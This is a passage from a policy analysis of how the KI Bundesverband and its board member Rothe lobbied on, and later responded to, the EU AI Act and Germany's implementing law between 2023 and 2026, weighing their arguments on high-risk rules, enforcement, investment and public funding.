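The wording on definitions comes from the European Commission's *Recital 12*. It excludes ordinary spreadsheets but not expert-written loan software if it reasons from its rules, which seems a better result than the association's proposal.

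The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out the exception for minor tasks. A system can qualify if it does a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human judgement, or prepares an assessment. It must also pose no significant risk of harm. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but must document that decision and register the system. Freshfields gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a procedural task. Software that copies applicants' qualifications into a table might therefore qualify, while software that ranks the applicants would not. Yusifli concludes from the article's legislative history that the changes made to it limit how many systems count as high-risk. But the exception excludes profiling, the automated evaluation of people's characteristics,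 so it offers little to start-ups whose products do this.

These matches do not prove that the association influenced the law. Parliament and the Council had each written an additional test for Annex III systems before the association welcomed the idea in the July paper. Other groups made the same arguments about models. Bitkom, a much larger German digital lobby, argued that developers cannot foresee every application and supported the three governments' proposal.

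The evidence for individual companies' influence is better. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that monitors and criticises corporate lobbying, counted 12 meetings from June to November 2023 between Aleph Alpha and German ministers or state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz. Andrulis also attended the cabinet's retreat in August. Lobbying papers show that Aleph Alpha wanted the law to regulate applications rather than models, a position the German government later adopted. In France, Mistral AI employed a former digital minister, Cédric O, as its main lobbyist.

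The timing and access make it plausible that these companies affected their governments' positions, although ministers had their own reasons to support a national AI industry. The final deal dropped most of Parliament's binding duties, such as checks on fundamental rights, and Andrulis afterwards praised "significant improvements on the finish line". Corporate Europe Observatory does not mention the association. Aleph Alpha had contributed to the association's July paper but evidently could reach the chancellor without the association's help.

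### From criticism to implementation

The association became more conciliatory once there was a deal, though in November 2023 it had already called the Act an important piece of legislation. After the final text leaked in January 2024, the KI Bundesverband (2024) welcomed the clarity and asked authorities to avoid the uneven enforcement seen with the GDPR.

Three days later, with Germany's approval still in doubt, the KI Bundesverband (2024) warned that the Act's failure might do more damage than its adoption. If it failed, the approaching European elections and the wait for a new Commission could leave companies uncertain for months about whether to introduce AI products. The association still wanted quick corrections, particularly to the definition of AI. Its tone had changed more than its position, because the realistic alternative to the Act was now a long delay rather than a better law.

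When Parliament approved the Act in March, the KI Bundesverband called it a compromise with "acceptable elements" that might yet become a "bureaucratic monster". Bienert asked for equal enforcement across Europe. In the German version of the statement, he warned against Germany going its own way while other countries applied laxer standards. The English version warns only against differences in general. Uniform enforcement would help any company that sells across borders, but the German wording suggests that the association was mainly worried about strict enforcement in Germany.

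In a submission to two federal ministries, the KI Bundesverband (2024) asked for guidelines, a catalogue of good practice and an end to duplicate procedures. It predicted that only a few large companies would be able to comply if standards came too late. In *Nationale Spielräume bei der Umsetzung des europäischen Gesetzes über Künstliche Intelligenz*, Kilian (2024) told the Bundestag that an existing federal authority should take charge. He wanted separate staff to run the regulatory sandboxes, so that companies would not avoid them for fear of attracting inspectors. He also asked for public programmes to help small firms with certification costs. These would ease a real burden, but they could also benefit CertifAI, the testing business he then ran.

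The German government's draft implementing law of February 2026 met several of these requests. It put the Federal Network Agency in charge of most supervision and treated a real-world test as approved if the authority did not answer within 30 days. But state authorities would supervise AI used by state bodies. The KI Bundesverband's *AI Act Durchführungsgesetz* (2026) warned members that a company selling software to schools might have to deal with 16 state authorities.

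In March, Kilian (2026) proposed in *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzesentwurf der Bundesregierung zur Durchführung der Verordnung über Künstliche Intelligenz* that states should have to explain publicly any departure from a common interpretation. He also doubted that 43 posts at the agency would be enough, since 20–40% of companies' AI systems could be high-risk. This range is based partly on the 2022 start-up survey, which is poor evidence for it. Still, a staff shortage would hurt both companies waiting for answers and the people the law protects.

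Kilian's proposal on appeals is harder to defend. Under the draft, a company would have to obey any order from the financial regulator while it appealed. He wanted this rule to apply only when there was a serious danger to financial stability or public safety, because an order against a company's only product could bankrupt the company. But unfair credit scoring would rarely reach that threshold, so a lender could keep using a discriminatory program until the appeal ended.

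An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The duties for AI in regulated products will follow in August 2028. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists late standards and delays in setting up national authorities among the reasons, as these had made compliance harder than expected. The association had predicted both problems. The postponement means that job applicants and borrowers must wait longer for the Act's protection.

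The amendment also allows the Commission to limit duties where product law already provides equivalent protection. It extends some relief to companies that have grown too large to count as SMEs. It also opens simplified quality management to all SMEs, so a start-up no longer loses that option when it hires its tenth employee.

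## What Rothe said in his own name, 2023–2025

In his own statements, Rothe mostly expressed concern that regulation would drive founders and investors out of Europe, a broader issue than the articles and definitions the association argues about in its papers. He made most of these statements between April and July 2023, while Parliament was finishing its version of the Act. Simple web searches found no interviews with him on the subject in Handelsblatt, the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung or Tagesspiegel, but they may have missed some.

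### The ChatGPT statement of April 2023

On 26 April 2023 the Bundestag's committee for education, research and technology assessment invited seven experts to discuss ChatGPT. The session was based on *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag* (2023), written by TAB, the parliament's technology assessment office, and published by the committee five days earlier. The Bundestag's agenda, *Tagesordnung 44. Sitzung* (2023), lists Rothe and Tina Klüwer as representatives of the KI Bundesverband.

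In his written statement (document 20(18)108a), Rothe argued that European companies had to adopt AI because companies without it would fall behind. He saw an acute danger that overly strict rules would push the development of AI models into other regions. He compared a European failure to develop and use AI on a large scale to deciding against computers or the internet.

Rothe wanted some regulation to prevent misuse and ensure that AI gives ethically defensible results. But he thought lawmakers should hold back in the short term and deal with data protection, safety and ethics in the long term. He recommended immediate investment in research, rules that promote innovation while taking ethics into account, and training for workers. He did not mention the AI Act or any particular duty, so it is unclear which rules he considered too strict.

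He also gave no evidence that companies would leave. The Act applies to anyone who sells in the EU, so a company that moves its developers to the United States still has to comply unless it also gives up its European customers. Some founders might do that and start with American customers, and jobs and investment could follow them. The worry is reasonable, but it is at least as much about where companies sell as where they develop their products.

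The case for waiting is weaker, because employers and banks were already using software to assess people, and the Act was going to give companies about two years to prepare anyway. Natali Helberger, a law professor in Amsterdam, told another Bundestag committee a month later that lawmakers should not wait until the models had become too big to regulate.

### Exact rules that can change quickly

Rothe also spoke at that 24 May 2023 hearing of the digital affairs committee, joining by video from New York. The Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen* (2023) records that the liberal FDP had suggested inviting him, but it wrongly calls him the association's chairman.

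Rothe's most detailed comments on the Act are in the Bundestag's verbatim record, *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023). He complained that the drafts were vague and asked for concrete, almost mathematical rules. He said lawmakers could, for example, define a metric for whether an algorithm is fair.

With a metric, a small company would know exactly what to test, but someone has to choose the metric first. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A program that picks exactly the qualified people makes no mistakes, so it is fair if fairness means equal error rates. But it picks 50% of the men and 30% of the women, so it is unfair if fairness means equal selection rates. Lawmakers cannot determine mathematically which definition the law should use.

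Rothe also wanted rules that could change quickly. Generative AI was absent from the Commission's draft but prominent in Parliament's, and he said even researchers could not predict the next 6 to 18 months. He proposed moving this part of regulation from the slow legislative process to the private sector or an expert task force. He suggested self-certification, private bodies that approve models the way Germany's TÜV organisations inspect cars, and expert review like that of the US Food and Drug Administration.

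These are very different kinds of oversight. Under self-certification, a developer judges its own product. A TÜV inspector comes from outside the company, and the FDA is a state authority that can keep a product off the market. The Commission's proposal already relied on self-assessment for most Annex III uses. Catelijne Muller, another expert at the hearing, wanted third-party checks instead. For most high-risk systems, a compulsory TÜV for AI would have been stricter than the proposal, but Rothe did not say whether he wanted it to be compulsory.

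It is also unclear whether experts would work faster than lawmakers. Gerhard Schabhüser, vice-president of Germany's IT security agency, told the hearing that certifying and auditing AI still required basic groundwork. The Act leaves much of the technical detail to standards, which private organisations write with help from industry experts. This is close to the division of labour Rothe wanted, but the standards were late.

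### High risk, high reward

Tech.co interviewed Rothe shortly after Parliament's vote in June 2023. He said that nobody was against regulation, that rules create clear guidelines and that the law should forbid some uses of AI. But he also said that fields the Act treats as high-risk, such as healthcare and mobility, could bring some of the largest benefits. He expected that too much regulation in the short term would create uncertainty and deter investors and talent from these fields. He thought the EU should encourage people to build high-risk systems.

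Uncertainty is more a reason to clarify the rules than to cut them. An investor can budget for a certificate that costs €300,000 and takes a year, but will find it harder to back a company that may owe that amount or nothing, depending on how an authority reads one line of Annex III. Scrapping the rules would not remove the uncertainty, because a hospital would still have to find out whether the software works and who is liable if it misses a tumour.

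The potential benefits do not justify weaker checks, because the possible harm is often just as large. Suppose 600 of 100,000 women who go for breast cancer screening have a tumour. A program might help radiologists find 30 tumours they would otherwise miss, or lead them to overlook 30 they would otherwise find, and only testing can show which. The potential benefit is a good reason to make the tests quick and affordable, and perhaps to subsidise them. It would support fewer rules only where the burden of a duty outweighs the harm it prevents, and Rothe did not give an example of such a duty.

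At the May hearing, an FDP member asked what compliance would cost. Rothe answered that nobody knew yet because the drafts kept changing, and that investors were a bigger problem. He said even European investors would rather invest in American companies because the US offered more legal certainty. He called Europe's appeal as a location rather sad and said that founders were leaving, but offered no figures. The funding figures in the 2026 count of German start-ups do not support his prediction, though they date from before the high-risk duties applied.

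Rothe also repeated the association's better-supported argument that regulation helps large companies. Philipp Hacker, a law professor who had advised the European Parliament, agreed at the same hearing and feared that the law would create a duopoly of Google and Microsoft.

Nicole Büttner, the head of Merantix Momentum and a member of Merantix's board, was more optimistic about investors in December 2023. In Tech.eu's *The missed opportunity of the EU AI Act*, she wrote that the risk classes should free up investment, since investors could now be sure of a product's risk level. She also complained that start-ups might need five compliance people among their first ten employees. The article appeared under her name alone, so neither point is evidence of Rothe's views.

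### Public money for start-ups and funds

Rothe co-wrote the KI Bundesverband's July 2023 trilogue paper, *The EU AI Act*, as a member of the association's board. The paper also includes a statement of his own, which he wrote as co-founder of Merantix. In it he welcomed regulatory sandboxes but did not think they would make European start-ups competitive, partly because companies could not be sure they would be allowed to sell what they had tested there. He asked for "substantial funding for ethically responsible AI startups and AI investment funds" and for a committee to choose the recipients.

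The adopted Act partly addresses his concern about sandboxes. The authority must give the company a report on the testing, and the bodies that later assess the product must take it into account. The report can speed up approval but does not guarantee it.

The request for public money is more awkward because Merantix ran an AI investment fund. Fund managers commonly charge about 2% a year of the money they manage and keep about a fifth of the profits. If the state put €10 million into a fund on those terms, the manager would earn about €200,000 a year before any of the start-ups succeeded. The paper does not mention Merantix's fund, although it names the company.

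The association also wanted its proposed investment plan to work partly through funds, which it considered more scalable, but the money was to go only to European AI companies. The paper does not show whether this idea came from Rothe.

There is a decent case for using funds, since fund managers already know how to select start-ups and private investors share the losses. But fund managers look for companies that will grow, and these are not necessarily the ones that struggle to pay for compliance. Grants for certification costs would help those companies more directly. Rothe's committee would also have to decide what "ethically responsible" means, which would give start-ups another vague requirement to meet.

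Rothe had also supported public spending at the May hearing. When a member of parliament asked about the association's call for €300 million to build computing infrastructure, Rothe said it would be a good start. He thought the state could often help a company more by buying from it than by giving it a grant. This is sensible, since a sale also shows other customers that the product is useful. Merantix might have gained from government purchases too, because Merantix Momentum lists the public sector among its industries.

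### The dangers he named

Rothe regards AI as neither good nor bad in itself. He told the May hearing that he had used a model to write a birthday card, and that someone could use the same model to spread fake news before an election. He took the same view in an ETH Zurich podcast interview, *The dawn of democracy for artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), and also discussed the need for government spending and regulation in Europe.

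Rothe told Tech.co that the law should forbid two uses of AI, manipulating elections and misusing personal data. His position on elections is stricter than the adopted Act, which bans some manipulative techniques but generally treats systems meant to influence voters as high-risk and so allows them under conditions.

Rothe also expected AI to replace some jobs and create others. At the hearing he said that there were long-term risks but nobody yet knew what they would look like, and that he himself was unsure about the long-term consequences. He did not go into more detail, and his silence about other risks does not show whether he takes them seriously.

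Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, disagreed at the hearing that risk depends only on use. She compared a foundation model to clay, whose supplier must make sure that it is not poisonous, whatever the potter makes from it. Her argument is convincing for bias and privacy. A model that has memorised someone's private data can reveal it in a harmless application as well as a dangerous one.

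Fake news fits Rothe's principle better, since the harm comes from what people do with the text. But the people who spread it may be anonymous or abroad, while only a few companies develop the leading models. Hacker suggested letting registered organisations test models and report dangerous outputs, which the developers would have to fix quickly. Rules that covered only users would not require developers to make those fixes.

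### The Sifted article of 2025

By 2025 Rothe was trying to persuade founders and investors that Europe was a good place for AI. *Trump is a gift to European AI* (Kilian and Rothe, 2025), published on the start-up news site Sifted on 11 March, invites Americans uncomfortable with Donald Trump's government to build companies in Europe. It describes a decade of European technology regulation, culminating in the AI Act, as "far too onerous" and harmful to productivity. But it also states that the Act does not affect 80–90% of enterprises and that regulation does not stop the best entrepreneurs.

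The evidence for the first claim has little to do with the AI Act. Kilian and Rothe cite a report in which Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, wrote that a third of Europe's "unicorns", start-ups worth more than a billion dollars, had moved abroad over regulatory and financial concerns. Draghi's figure covers companies founded between 2008 and 2021, and the Act only entered into force in August 2024. When the article appeared, the Act's bans and a duty to train staff applied, but the expensive duties for high-risk AI systems did not.

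The article is also hard to reconcile with Rothe's 2023 warning that founders were leaving because of regulation. One possible explanation is that the Act's final text had removed some of the uncertainty. Another is that he was trying to change a law in 2023, whereas in 2025 he was addressing the founders and investors whom Merantix needs. When he became chairman that November, his statement in the KI Bundesverband's press release was about industry rather than the Act. He said that connecting German industry with AI companies would decide whether Europe could produce new global champions.

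Kilian and Rothe give no source for the 80–90%. They say most enterprises either have no "AI system" in the legal sense or have none that is high-risk, and so face only transparency duties. They cite Commission guidance that, in their reading, excludes the simple statistical models that banks widely use for credit risk. If they are right, a basic credit scorecard would fall outside the Act even though credit scoring is on the Annex III list. But the guidance does not bind the courts, so a bank that relies on it takes a risk.

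The figure and the 2022 survey, in which 33–50% of AI start-ups' systems counted as high-risk, can both be true because most enterprises are not AI start-ups. The table shows how this could work in an invented economy of 1,000 enterprises.

| Group | Enterprises | With high-risk duties | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI start-ups | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Other enterprises, some of which use AI for hiring or lending | 950 | 100 | 11% |
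| All enterprises | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |

Here 88% of enterprises have no high-risk duties, but only 60% of AI start-ups have none. The article gives its figure to explain what the changes in EU policy mean for founders, so the figure is misleading for anyone starting an AI company. In the 2026 count, about 75% of German AI start-ups had no high-risk use. Kilian's later estimate of 20–40% does not contradict the article either, because it refers to companies' AI systems.
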